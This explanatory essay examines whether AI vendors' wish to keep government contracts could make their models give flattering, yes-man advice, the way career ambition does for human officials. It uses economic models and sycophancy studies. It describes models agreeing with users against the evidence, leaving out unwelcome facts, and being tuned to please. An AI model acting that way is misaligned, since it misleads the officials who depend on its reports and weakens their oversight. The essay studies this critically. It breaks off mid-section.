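# Do AI companies' commercial incentives replace career ambition as a source of flattering advice to governments?

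## Why human advisers flatter, and what changes when the adviser is bought from a company

Leaders depend on other people for most of what they know about their own policies, and those people often have reasons to please them. Political writers have long described advisers who tell rulers what they want to hear, and economists have since explained why even fairly honest people with a sensible boss do the same. Governments have now begun to put some of their questions to AI models instead. An *AI adviser* here means an AI model that a leader or official uses to brief, analyse or recommend. It has no salary or career to protect, so it may lack the usual reason to flatter. But a government gets its model from an *AI vendor*, meaning the company that trains the model and sells access to it, or an intermediary that resells it. Vendors want to keep their customers, and that commercial motive could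 also lead to flattering advice.

Suppose a transport minister favours a new rail line and asks the head of her planning unit what it will cost. He wants to become deputy secretary, and she has a large say in who gets that post. He estimates 10 billion, but he gathers from her remarks in meetings that she expects a figure closer to 4 billion. A week later she asks an AI model the same question. The model can't be promoted, but the company that supplies it has a contract with the ministry that is up for renewal in the spring.

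### Career concerns

Economists call the pressure on the planning official *career concerns*, meaning the effect that wanting future promotion, reappointment or employment has on how an adviser behaves now. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) gives the standard account. An employer cannot see a worker's ability directly and has to infer it from results, which also depend on effort and luck. Even though no contract ties pay to results, good results raise the employer's estimate of the worker's ability, and that estimate sets future wages, so the worker puts in effort to look more able.

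Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm an employer, depending on how closely the worker's return on his reputation aligns with the firm's return on its money. The two align fairly well for an engineer, because people can see whether his bridges stand. They may align less well for an adviser, because listeners judge him when he gives the advice, which may be years before anyone learns whether it was right. An adviser who wants to look well informed therefore has reason to avoid a surprising figure even when his evidence supports it, since listeners may well attribute it to poor information.

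So career concerns explain why the official cares what the minister thinks of him, but not yet why he would lean toward her view.

### Prendergast's model of the yes-man

Canice Prendergast supplied that second part in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). The model concerns subjective evaluation, in which a supervisor has no objective measure of a worker's performance and so rewards him on her own judgement of it. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism plainly.

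The boss needs an estimate of an unknown number, such as the cost of the rail line. The worker can study the question, and the harder he works, the more accurate his findings are. She cannot observe how hard he works, and she cannot check his report against the truth, which will come out late or never. But she has a rough estimate of her own, so she rewards him according to how close his report comes to it.

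It is reasonable for her to pay a worker for closeness to her own figure, because this rewards care. Both figures estimate the same quantity, so a careful worker's figure will on average be closer to hers than a careless worker's. Suppose the error in her estimate has variance 1 (variance is the average squared size of the error). If a careful worker's error also has variance 1, the average squared distance between the two figures is 2. If a careless worker's error has variance 4, it is 5.

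The evaluator rewards the worker when his report comes close to her own estimate. If he picks up a hint of what she thinks, he can get closer by using the hint than by relying on his own work alone. He therefore shifts his report toward what she already believes, which is called the *yes-man effect*.

We can compute the size of the shift for the rail line if we assume that neither the minister nor the official knew anything useful about the cost beforehand. The official's own figure is 10, and he has a hint that the minister's is 4. His figure and hers each differ from the true cost, and the hint differs from her figure, by independent errors of variance 1. He wants to report the number that will, on average, be closest to her figure.

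- His own figure misses the truth with variance 1, and her figure misses the truth with variance 1, so as a guide to *her* figure his own has variance 2.
- The hint is a guide to her figure with variance 1.
- The best guess weights each guide by the inverse of its variance. The hint therefore counts twice as much as his own work, which gives it a weight of 2/3 and leaves 1/3 for his own figure.

He reports (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 4) = 6. The honest report is 10, because she asked what he had found and can combine it with her own view herself. (A gap of six is large for errors of this size, but the weights do not depend on the gap.) Her view is also evidence about the cost, so an open-minded analyst ought to move a little toward it. An analyst who used the hint only as evidence would put 2/3 on his own figure and 1/3 on the hint, and would report 8. The official goes two billion lower only because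 he wants to match her.

If the minister takes the 6 at face value and averages it with her own 4, she plans for a line that costs 5 billion. With the honest report, she would have planned for 7 billion. A shrewder minister knows that the official shades his report towards what he thinks her view is, but she cannot fully correct for this because she does not know exactly what he thinks it is. She can work backwards from his report and her own view to an estimate whose error has variance 5, compared with 1 for the honest report, so some of the information is lost for good even though she isn't fooled.

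The hint also weakens the worker's incentive to work. Without the hint, carelessness raises his average squared distance from 2 to 5, and he suffers for it. Once he has it, carelessness raises the distance only from about 0.67 to about 0.83, so he can skip most of the work and lose little. The Overcoming Bias post therefore concludes that a boss in the model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment.

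The adviser shades his report towards the minister's opinion because she is trying to reward effort. She wants the truth, would be glad to hear 10 if she could tell that it came from careful work, and judges his report against her own opinion only because she has no better measure. This can happen without vanity on her part or much dishonesty on his, beyond responding to the reward. If she paid him the same whatever he reported, he would have no reason to shade his report, but he would also have less reason to do the analysis.

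Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to forgo incentive pay so that its workers keep their reasons for honesty. Prendergast also predicted more centralised decisions than there would be without the urge to conform, which makes sense if the people at the top can learn less from those below. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) argued that where supervisors can indulge personal preferences, firms will loosen the link between pay and performance and hand out rewards by bureaucratic procedure, partly because checking up on the supervisors directly would also create yes-men. Fixed pay scales and promotion boards in a civil service closely resemble this arrangement, though they may have been set up for other reasons.

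Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a suitably designed contract can in theory get both honesty and effort from the same worker. Whether it does depends on the standard used to reward him. de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, studied a worker who gains only if the manager's final estimate, which draws on his report, turns out to be close to the truth. Such a worker has no reason to bend his report toward her opinion, though she may still prefer to keep her information from him, because knowing it can weaken his drive to find out more. Advice on next month's inflation figure is much closer to this case than advice on a rail line that will open in twelve years, because it can soon be checked against the outcome.

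### Vanity, and bosses who announce their views

Real bosses differ from the one in Prendergast's model, mostly in ways that encourage more flattery. Many enjoy agreement. In a 2010 talk from Stanford eCorner, Stanford University's collection of talks on entrepreneurship, a speaker on management reports research in which people liked a flatterer more even when they knew the flattery was false. The speaker adds that people tend to dislike whoever brings bad news. These reactions give an adviser a second reason to agree, in addition to the one in the model.

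Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tried to measure this kind of conformity in the laboratory. Three workers performed a task, and a manager then chose one of them to get a higher payoff. The participants had also stated their opinions on four topics in artistic taste and public policy, unrelated to the task. In one version of the experiment, the workers learned the manager's opinion and could revise their own before the manager saw it, and a majority did. In a control version, chance set the payoffs, so workers had nothing to gain by pleasing the manager. They still moved somewhat toward the manager's opinion, but the comparison showed that most of the movement in the first version was strategic. Most managers rewarded the best performers, but a significant proportion favoured workers who seemed to share their views. When the researchers tied managers'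 pay to the workers' output, managers gave performance more weight but still preferred the like-minded, and workers conformed as much as before, though charging them to change their opinions did discourage it.

People lose little by abandoning an opinion about art, and an official who misreports the price of a railway risks much more than a laboratory subject does. The study is still useful here because some managers rewarded agreement even though they could see a measure of performance. This suggests that better measurement reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

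The model doesn't fully explain flattery, because it predicts that bosses would guard their opinions, and in practice bosses with yes-men make theirs plain. The Overcoming Bias post raises this puzzle and suggests that most bosses answer to somebody above them who will judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A minister who must defend her rail line in cabinet may want a document that supports her more than she wants another estimate. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits government well, and it means that some of the demand for flattering advice comes from leaders who know what they are asking for.

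### An adviser with no promotion to seek

For this kind of work, governments mostly buy large language models, which are programs that produce text one fragment at a time, each with a probability that depends on the text so far. The model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, determine those probabilities. The company first adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next fragment across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant.

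In a later stage of training, the company shows people two responses to the same request and asks which they prefer. It uses many such comparisons to build a second program that predicts how much people would like a given response. The model generates responses, the second program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and others less likely. A score used this way is called a *reward signal*. Companies also get reward signals from users' approving and disapproving clicks, from other models that grade responses against written principles, and from automatic checks. These checks can often show whether an answer in mathematics or computer code is right, but they can't verify an estimate of what a railway will cost in twelve years.

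A model trained on ratings can learn to agree with its users. A rater who cannot verify an answer may prefer the one that fits what he already believes, and training then makes such answers more common. Researchers call the result *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user where the evidence does not warrant it. Users often hint at the answer they want in the wording of a request. A model can learn much more about the minister's view from "Set out the case that the eastern line will cost about 4 billion" than the official could pick up in a meeting.

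The official and the model can therefore produce the same assessment for different reasons. The official shades his figure because of what this minister can do for him. The model has no career concerns, in the economists' sense, because it has no post, pay or grade that her satisfaction could affect. Its parameters ordinarily stay fixed while her staff use it. If its answer favours her position, that comes from earlier training on the preferences of people who have probably never met her, and from any instructions placed before her request.

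The incentives to flatter apply to people all along the chain between the company and the minister. The company that trains the model has revenue at stake, and perhaps a reputation with other governments. Its sales managers may have targets for public-sector contracts, and its product teams may have to answer for how much customers use the model and how highly they rate it. Often a reseller sits between the company and the ministry. It may package the model with its own software, write standing instructions for it and depend on a handful of government clients. The official who chose the product also has a stake, because if the minister finds it tiresome, she may come to doubt his judgement.

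That last person is in much the same position as the head of the planning unit. He can switch to a more agreeable model, soften the standing instructions, or cut the unwelcome part of an answer before the leader sees it. Officials can still flatter her in these ways wherever they stand between her and the model. An AI adviser also introduces a seller, which has a financial stake in her satisfaction and some control over how the model responds.

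A vendor's commercial interest can affect a model's advice the way career ambition affects an official's only if the vendor notices that it loses something when a government customer is displeased, and responds by making the model more agreeable. Economists disagree about whether competition discourages flattery in general. Walter Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that markets cure the problem because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the real trouble lies in government, which has no such feedback. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that competition for a prize can itself turn employees into yes-men who agree too much with preconceived ideas. An AI vendor that sells to a ministry doesn't fit neatly into either of Block's cases, because it faces a market but its customer is a government.

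Three views are plausible. The first is that the pressure to flatter moves from the adviser to the company, because a vendor that wants its contract renewed has the same reason to please the minister as an official who wants her to promote him. The second is that companies gain more from being accurate, because a vendor has many customers and could lose far more than one contract if bad advice is traced back to it. The third is that companies do feel pressure to flatter, but it is weaker than an official's and different in kind, because one minister's approval matters little to a company whose product is built for millions of users, so any flattery will be a general habit of agreeing with whoever asks.

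## The view that the pressure moves from the adviser to the company

On the first view, the pressure to flatter moves from the head of the planning unit to the vendor whose contract the ministry may renew. *Renewal pressure* is the vendor's interest in keeping a customer who may leave if displeased. The view holds only if renewal pressure works roughly as career ambition does in the yes-man model and the vendor has some way to make its AI's answers more agreeable in response.

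### From promotion to renewal

Most parts of the yes-man model have a counterpart in the contract.

| In the planning unit | In the contract |
|---|---|
| The official wants promotion | The vendor wants renewal |
| The minister appraises his work | The ministry judges how satisfied it is with the model |
| She can't check his estimate before she decides on the post | The ministry can't check the model's estimate before the renewal date |
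| He has a hint of her opinion | The vendor knows what its customers like to read |
| He shades his report toward her opinion | The vendor supplies a model that tends to agree |

When a ministry decides whether to renew its contract for a model, it can't yet tell whether most of the model's policy advice was right. It relies instead on things it can observe, such as how often staff use the model and whether anyone senior has complained. These are sensible measures, since a careless model would presumably annoy people too. But a minister who expects a rail line to cost 4 billion may well find a model that keeps estimating 10 billion less useful than one that estimates 5 billion, so her opinion of the rail line affects her opinion of the product.

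The hint reaches the vendor's product in two stages. The vendor's staff learn from ratings, usage records and sales meetings what kinds of answers customers like, though they have probably never heard of the eastern line. The minister then hints at the answer she wants through the wording of her request, and *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing advanced AI systems, notes that models also respond to cues about what an evaluator would approve of. So a vendor can please ministers without knowing what any of them thinks, by supplying a model that agrees with whoever is using it.

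Such a model could defer to the minister more than the official did. He had to guess her figure from her remarks in meetings, so he still put a third of the weight on his own work. If she writes "about 4 billion" in her request, the model does not have to guess. If training had rewarded it only for closeness to her figure, it would answer 4 billion regardless of the evidence. She would then plan for a line costing 4 billion and believe that she had checked the number. In practice, raters and automatic checks also penalise errors they can detect, but they detect few in twelve-year cost forecasts.

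The usual defences against yes-men also fit a vendor badly. A vendor on a fixed-term contract lacks the fixed pay that Prendergast's argument favours, since its future revenue from the ministry depends on whether the ministry chooses to renew. A ministry could try to write the kind of contract that Ewerhart and Schmitz described, but it would need something to measure. The market discipline that Block relied on may not help much either, because a ministry that overspends on a railway doesn't go bankrupt and so is under less pressure to notice that its vendor misled it.

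### Users and government buyers

Renewal pressure can reach a vendor from its users in general or from a particular government, and the two channels work quite differently.

An AI company gauges user satisfaction from millions of people, who rate answers, return more or less often, and keep or cancel subscriptions. No single user matters to the company, which changes its product to raise the averages. If people on average prefer answers that agree with them, the company will end up selling a product that tends to agree with its users, even if nobody decides to flatter them.

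Nearly everyone who has argued that commercial incentives favour sycophancy has written about pressure on the company, and about consumers rather than governments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with people seeking advice on personal conflicts. They concluded that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt a product and keep using it. Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, attributes the incentive to companies' need for wide adoption and a return on very large investments. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025), by former US consumer-protection officials, lists remedies but says that firms are unlikely to adopt them unprompted, because doing so may conflict with how they make money.

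Others make a stronger claim. In *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that "corporate for-profit decisions" make chatbots sycophantic, and that nothing in the technology does. Zivit Inbar, a consultant who works on international AI standards, told the workplace magazine Reworked that sycophantic AI is "both a design flaw and a commercial choice". She was talking about offices, which are a little closer to government, but she gave the same reason, that users prefer validation.

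Consumers have sometimes openly pushed a company toward flattery. Eisikovits and Turner write in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew an older model when it launched a new one in the summer of 2025. Subscribers who missed the old model's enthusiastic agreement complained so loudly that the company restored their access to it.

A government contract involves one buyer and a large sum, and a few people with wide discretion decide whether to renew it. One minister's irritation, which would barely affect an average over millions of users, may therefore decide the renewal. Unlike other customers, a government can also regulate or investigate the vendor, or bar it from business with every agency at once. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to allow certain military uses.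 Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) notes that its rival OpenAI struck its own agreement within hours. The dispute was over permitted uses, not candid advice, but a vendor's managers could reasonably conclude that displeasing the government is risky in general.

Writers on sycophancy in government work mostly attribute it to how companies train models, and say little about contracts. Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) examines military models that help plan operations and choose targets. The Asser Institute's summary of the article, also titled *Digital yes-men* (2025), gives the example of a model that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. Kwik blames the agreeable language in training data and raters who favour answers that match their beliefs. If that explanation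 is right, an army that builds its own model, as the Dutch army is doing with DefGPT, could have the same problem even with no vendor involved.

*Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (Laperruque, 2026) comes closer to the commercial argument. Companies already sell police forces and prosecutors tools that draft reports and summarise case files. Laperruque expects officers to favour a tool that describes their conduct as calm and professional, and investigators to favour one that supports their suspicions. Higher ratings and heavier use then make the tools more agreeable, which increases their use further. He uses the vendors' financial interest to explain why they resist independent tests, and he doesn't base his argument on contract renewals.

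Eisikovits and Turner warn about generals and public health leaders who hear what they like, and separately observe that flattery keeps users coming back. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page also tells personnel that companies' financial incentives may worsen AI flattery. The claim that a vendor would flatter a ministry to keep its contract is a plausible inference that combines the danger described by writers on government with the incentive described by writers on consumers.

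### How the pressure could reach an answer

A vendor can make a model's advice to a minister more flattering by changing the model or the system around it, though it can't soften each reply individually. It can do this in several ways, some of them without intending to flatter.

Training is the most thorough of these. Companies first train a model to predict text, then usually to imitate sample answers to requests, which is called *instruction tuning*, and finally on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after every stage in three models whose makers had published the intermediate versions. The three tests covered giving up a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with a user's stated opinions, and sparing the feelings of someone who asks for advice. After instruction tuning, each model's score on each test was already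 at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data matters more than users' preferences, and that developers gain from the engagement while users bear most of the risk. This supports the first view because it places the cause inside the company. On the test of personal advice, instruction tuning raised the scores from between 41% and 53% to between 75% and 84%. But the same results count against Schneier's claim that for-profit decisions explain everything. The models gave up correct answers under pressure more often before instruction tuning than after, and two of the three models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit with no subscriptions to protect. A commercial motive may better explain why a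 company leaves sycophancy in place than how the sycophancy arose.

Companies can also make a model more sycophantic without intending to, when they only want it to sound friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* (2026). The warm versions were around 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs, and they made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as medical advice. Versions retrained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals, so the warmth itself seems to have been responsible.

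Choosing which version of a model to release can have a similar effect. A company may try several versions on a sample of users and release the one they rate highest or return to most often. This favours agreeable versions even if nobody set out to make any of them agreeable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model because users who tried it had responded well, then soon withdrew it as too flattering. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for AI companies, asks whether they have compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions to see which keeps more paying customers, which would tell them fairly precisely how many customers they would lose by offering a more candid model.

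A *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, is much easier to change. Rewriting one takes minutes and doesn't change the model's parameters, and a reseller can do it as easily as the company that trained the model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows how much instructions can change a model's behaviour. Participants in the experiment faced decisions on matters such as investments and public policy, and said which way they leaned before some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap grew to 59 points.

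Vendors also make separate versions for governments, so they can change the model for one customer without changing everyone else's. The magazine Reason, citing The Verge, reports that versions of Anthropic's Claude for government use have looser restrictions, and that the company has not published the modified principles behind them. Such versions show that a government can receive a model that outsiders haven't examined, although looser restrictions are not flattery and a defence ministry may have good reasons to want them. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are testing whether sycophancy can vary by user. If it can, a vendor could in principle give a minister's office a more flattering model than it gives the analysts.

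Leaving things out may be the hardest of these to catch, because checking the answers for errors would not reveal it. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it could do that without saying anything untrue. A model asked about the rail line might describe the savings from a new tunnelling method and never mention what comparable lines had cost. Laperruque describes a more serious case, in which a prosecutor's tool labels too little of a case file as evidence that the law requires the prosecution to share with the defence. A nervous vendor might also train a model to avoid a subject altogether, such as a minister's past forecasts.

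### When pleasing the customer pays

Whether a vendor would want to do any of this depends on what it risks. *Attribution* means that someone discovers that advice was wrong and traces it to the vendor that supplied it. As an illustration, and not as a description of how any company decides, suppose that a vendor gains by pleasing its customer when

added chance of renewal × value of the contract > chance of attribution × resulting loss.

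If a contract is worth $200 million and an agreeable model raises the chance of renewal from 60% to 80%, pleasing the customer is worth $40 million on average (0.20 × $200 million). If attribution would cost the vendor $500 million in lost customers and legal claims, pleasing the customer is profitable on average as long as the chance of attribution is below 8% (40/500).

For advice on a railway, the chance that the model is blamed for a bad estimate may be below 8%. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the flattering estimate proves badly wrong, a one-half chance that anyone then goes back to the advice, and a one-quarter chance that they blame the model rather than the minister, the builders or inflation. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that the model is blamed, so the vendor still gains from flattery.

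Delay also favours flattery. The ministry renews the contract in the spring, but the bad results may take twelve years to appear. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year values a $500 million loss in twelve years at about $159 million today, so flattery is profitable as long as the chance of attribution is below 25%. The government's wider powers add to the incentive. If an offended buyer has a 2% chance of shutting the vendor out of other public business worth $2 billion, avoiding the offence is worth another $40 million. Without discounting, that raises the break-even chance of attribution from 8% to 16%.

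Other assumptions would weaken the case. The contract's value should be measured as profit. If a quarter of the $200 million is profit, the gain falls to $10 million and the break-even chance of attribution to 2%. The example also depends heavily on the assumed 20-point rise in the chance of renewal. If agreeableness adds only two points, the gain on the full $200 million is $4 million, and a 0.8% chance of attribution cancels it.

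The company may never make this calculation, and the people who make the choices may not bear the same losses. A sales manager with a bonus for this year's renewals may have left before the line opens. One of Georgetown Law's questions is whether the executives responsible for sycophancy earn more when user numbers or revenue per user rise. Where they do, ordinary career concerns affect decisions inside the vendor, and a loss to the company in ten years' time will do little to restrain those executives.

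### One model in every office

A model can serve a whole government, so the same tendency to agree turns up wherever officials use it, whereas a courtier can flatter only the people he meets. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists StateChat at the State Department, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT at the Defense Department, and ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI offers to agencies generally. Inbar makes the same point about companies, saying the dynamic "scales across the entire system".

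A sycophantic model may give different users different answers. If the treasury thinks the line will cost 12 billion and the minister thinks it will cost 4 billion, the model may agree with each of them. The danger is greater when everyone already knows what the minister thinks. Her private office, the planning unit and the finance team each paste her draft into a request, and each gets back a figure near 4 billion. She takes their agreement as confirmation, although all three offices asked the same model about her own estimate.

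Rivalry among human flatterers gives a leader some protection, because one adviser can gain by showing that another has misled her. If the whole government uses the same AI adviser, it has no such rival. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in March 2026 that military users might become too dependent on a single untrustworthy tool, as Washington Technology reports in *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026). He was talking about sabotage and malfunction, but dependence on one tool would spread a flattering slant just as well.

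Buying from several vendors might not give a leader the missing rival adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Human colleagues can still object, if the leader keeps listening to them. Kwik expects sycophancy to make military organisations trust models too much over time, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that commanders may become too willing to defer to algorithmic recommendations.

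Leaders may also discount a model's flattery less than a person's. The minister knows that the head of the planning unit wants the deputy secretary's post, so she can partly allow for that ambition when judging the advice. She may see no reason to do the same with a model that has no ambitions and writes in an even tone. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had used a non-sycophantic one. Laperruque expects the same of police tools, whose slanted summaries would seem to a court to come from an unbiased source.

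Conlon and Schwardmann give some reason to doubt that the harm is always so large. Their ordinary chatbot flattered people but still moved their choices away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it also gave them useful information. They suggest that users may learn to discount a chatbot's agreement, as employers discount good grades when everyone gets an A. But their participants were making their own decisions and had no subordinates consulting the same chatbot on their behalf. A minister who has learned to ignore the praise would still have trouble allowing for the cost comparison the model left out, because she doesn't know it is missing.

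## The view that companies gain more from being accurate

On this view, companies gain more from being accurate because they have other customers to keep. The head of the planning unit has only one minister to please, but the vendor also hopes to sell to the minister's successor, who may belong to another party and would be glad to show that his predecessor paid for bad advice. If the ministry has kept the model's answers, he can look them up. The vendor's other customers include a treasury that distrusts the rail line, foreign governments, and banks that lose money on wrong answers. Suppose the vendor holds fifty similar contracts and gives one customer a flattering estimate to keep its contract. If the estimate causes a scandal and a tenth of the contracts are cancelled, the vendor loses five.

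A vendor can also prove its quality through testing in a way that an official can't. AI companies already advertise their models' scores on public tests, and a ministry can write its own. An accurate vendor should welcome such tests. Companies also don't seem to be drifting towards flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in sycophancy over time across the models they compared.

News companies have faced the choice between telling customers the truth and agreeing with them for much longer than AI companies have. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) describes the usual view among economists that readers buy news for information and competition pushes each outlet to be more accurate. Inaccuracy does hurt a newspaper when it is exposed. In 2003, two of the New York Times's top editors resigned after one of its reporters was found to have invented material. But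 a newspaper's reputation depends on what its readers believe is accurate, and they often can't check.

### How a good reputation can reward slant

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) modeled a firm whose customers want only the truth but can't directly observe how good its information is. Some firms always find the truth, while others sometimes get it wrong. Customers judge which kind a firm is from what it tells them, and its future profits depend on their judgment.

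We can treat the minister as the customer. She expects 80 of every 100 projects like her rail line to stay within budget and 20 to overrun. She thinks the vendor is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary, and an ordinary vendor's findings are right 90% of the time.

- An excellent vendor would warn of an overrun in 20 cases out of a hundred.
- An honest ordinary vendor would warn of one in 26 cases, made up of 18 of the 20 real overruns and 8 false alarms among the other 80 projects.

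A warning is therefore slightly more likely to come from an ordinary vendor than from an excellent one. When the minister hears a warning, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the vendor is excellent from 50% to 43% (20/46). When she hears that the project will stay within budget, she should raise it to 52% (80/154). She can do this without vanity, because bad sources contradict well-founded beliefs more often than good sources do.

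An ordinary vendor can therefore look better by withholding some of its warnings. It gains from this until it warns as rarely as an excellent vendor, which means withholding 6 of its 26 warnings, or 23%. The minister then hears about roughly 14 of the 20 real overruns instead of 18. She may understand all this and still not know which reassurances are false.

This is the yes-man effect again, with a company in the official's place. It is a problem for the accuracy view because the company's wish to be known for accuracy causes it. Gentzkow and Shapiro also show that where excellent companies are rare, a rule forcing honest reports would make the company better off, since customers would pay more for the reports, and would leave customers no worse off. The company can't get the same benefit by promising to be honest, because customers can't tell whether it is keeping the promise.

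### When the truth comes out

The incentive changes if customers may later learn the truth. In the example, an ordinary vendor that replaces a warning with a reassurance gains about 8 percentage points of reputation if the truth never emerges. If the truth emerges and the reassurance was false, the minister knows that the vendor is ordinary. Suppose the vendor had no opinion before it studied the project, so its warning is 90% likely to be right, and its future profits rise in proportion to the minister's estimate of its quality. Honesty is then more profitable if the chance of the truth emerging exceeds about 17%.

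For the rail line, the chance that anyone traces a bad estimate to the model is about 12%, based on the earlier figures. That is too low to keep the vendor honest, even before accounting for the twelve-year wait.

Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for this pattern in several kinds of forecast. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Few people have strong loyalties about rain, so Gentzkow and Shapiro also examined football predictions by the sports editor of the New York Times from 1994 to 2000. Local readers presumably wanted the local teams to win. After allowing for the betting odds, the editor picked the Giants more often than average and the Jets less often, so he showed no general favouritism towards local teams. Local opinion seems to have counted for more where readers couldn't check a claim against a result. A 1938 study quoted by Gentzkow and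 Shapiro described Southern newspaper editors who privately opposed lynching but printed the views of the people their revenue depended on.

Competition helps in their model because a rival's report can expose a false one. They found some support for this in local television coverage of the 2000 US presidential election. Across 58 media markets, speaking time was split more equally between Bush and Gore where more stations had local news, by about a third of a standard deviation per additional station. This is a correlation, and equal time is only a rough measure of accuracy.

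The rivals in the model are also independent and learn the truth for certain before they report, which may not be true of AI vendors. When one owner controls all the outlets and they share the same quality, adding more outlets has no effect, because none will contradict another. Two resellers that package the same company's AI model are much closer to that case than to real competition, so a ministry could buy from both and gain very little.

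Having customers with opposed opinions can also give a firm some reason to be accurate. If a firm's customers are split evenly between two opposite beliefs and the truth never emerges, the firm loses as much with one half by slanting its reports as it gains with the other, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to make it report honestly. This reasoning applies when every customer gets the same report, as a newspaper's readers do. An AI model can agree with the minister and then with the treasury, so a broad customer base restrains a vendor only if those customers compare what they were told.

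### Customers who enjoy agreement

Gentzkow and Shapiro's customers would rather have the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer considered readers who enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. These readers also dislike slant, since it leaves them to work out the facts for themselves, so the newspaper that pleases them most prints a compromise:

report = (*a* × belief + *c* × evidence) / (*a* + *c*),

where *a* measures how much readers enjoy agreement and *c* how much they dislike slant. Suppose the two are equal. If everyone in the ministry believes that the line will cost 4 billion and the evidence points to 10 billion, the most popular adviser reports 7 billion.

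Adding a second supplier doesn't change that figure. Both offer 7 billion because customers like it best, and they compete on price instead. So when customers share the same beliefs, competition gives them the same slant at a lower price. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that a country's readers may largely agree on foreign affairs, and beliefs within a defence ministry could easily be more uniform than the public's.

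When customers disagree, competition can make each supplier less accurate. Suppose officials' beliefs are spread evenly from 4 billion to 12 billion. A single supplier would slant toward the middle of that range, 8 billion, and report 9 billion. Two suppliers would have to undercut each other's prices if their products were similar, so in the model they slant in opposite directions, beyond the beliefs of even their most extreme customers. One slants toward 2 billion and reports 6 billion, while the other slants toward 14 billion and reports 12 billion.

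An official who consults two suppliers with opposite slants can do much better than one who relies on either. If the suppliers slant only by leaving out facts, each includes what the other omits. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does. Officials may lose this benefit with AI advice, because a vendor whose model adapts to each user doesn't need to pick a side, and two such models may omit the same facts.

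The two papers disagree about competition mainly because they assume different customers. A rival that exposes a vendor's flattering estimate takes business from that vendor if the minister wants the truth, but may only annoy her if she wants support for a railway she has already announced. Experiments with ordinary users have had mixed results. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful, whereas *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that sycophancy increased trust. A ministry may contain both kinds of customer, with budget analysts who need an accurate figure and a private office that needs one it can quote publicly.

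### Choosing between two systems

Newspaper readers mostly stay with one paper, but buyers of AI can put the same question to two systems and pick the better answer. Companies also use such comparisons in training. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) asked whether this kind of contest rewards honesty when each system's only goal is to be picked.

The basic model has a judge and two speakers. One speaker is an expert who knows the answer. The other, called a quack, knows nothing but can produce a plausible guess. The judge wants to pick the expert and must pick one of them. She has some knowledge of her own, which neither speaker can see.

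Suppose the rail line could cost anything from 2 billion to 12 billion, with every figure equally likely. The minister's private estimate is never wrong by more than 1 billion, so she can reject any answer further from it than that. If only one answer remains, it came from the expert. If both remain, she has no reason to believe one over the other, and how she chooses between them matters a great deal.

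If the judge tosses a coin, the quack should avoid guesses at the ends of the scale. A guess of 7 billion falls within her range 20% of the time, but a guess of 12 billion does so only 10% of the time, because possible costs lie on only one side of it. Hörner and Onuchic treat this strategy as a form of sycophancy because it favours answers the judge is already inclined to accept.

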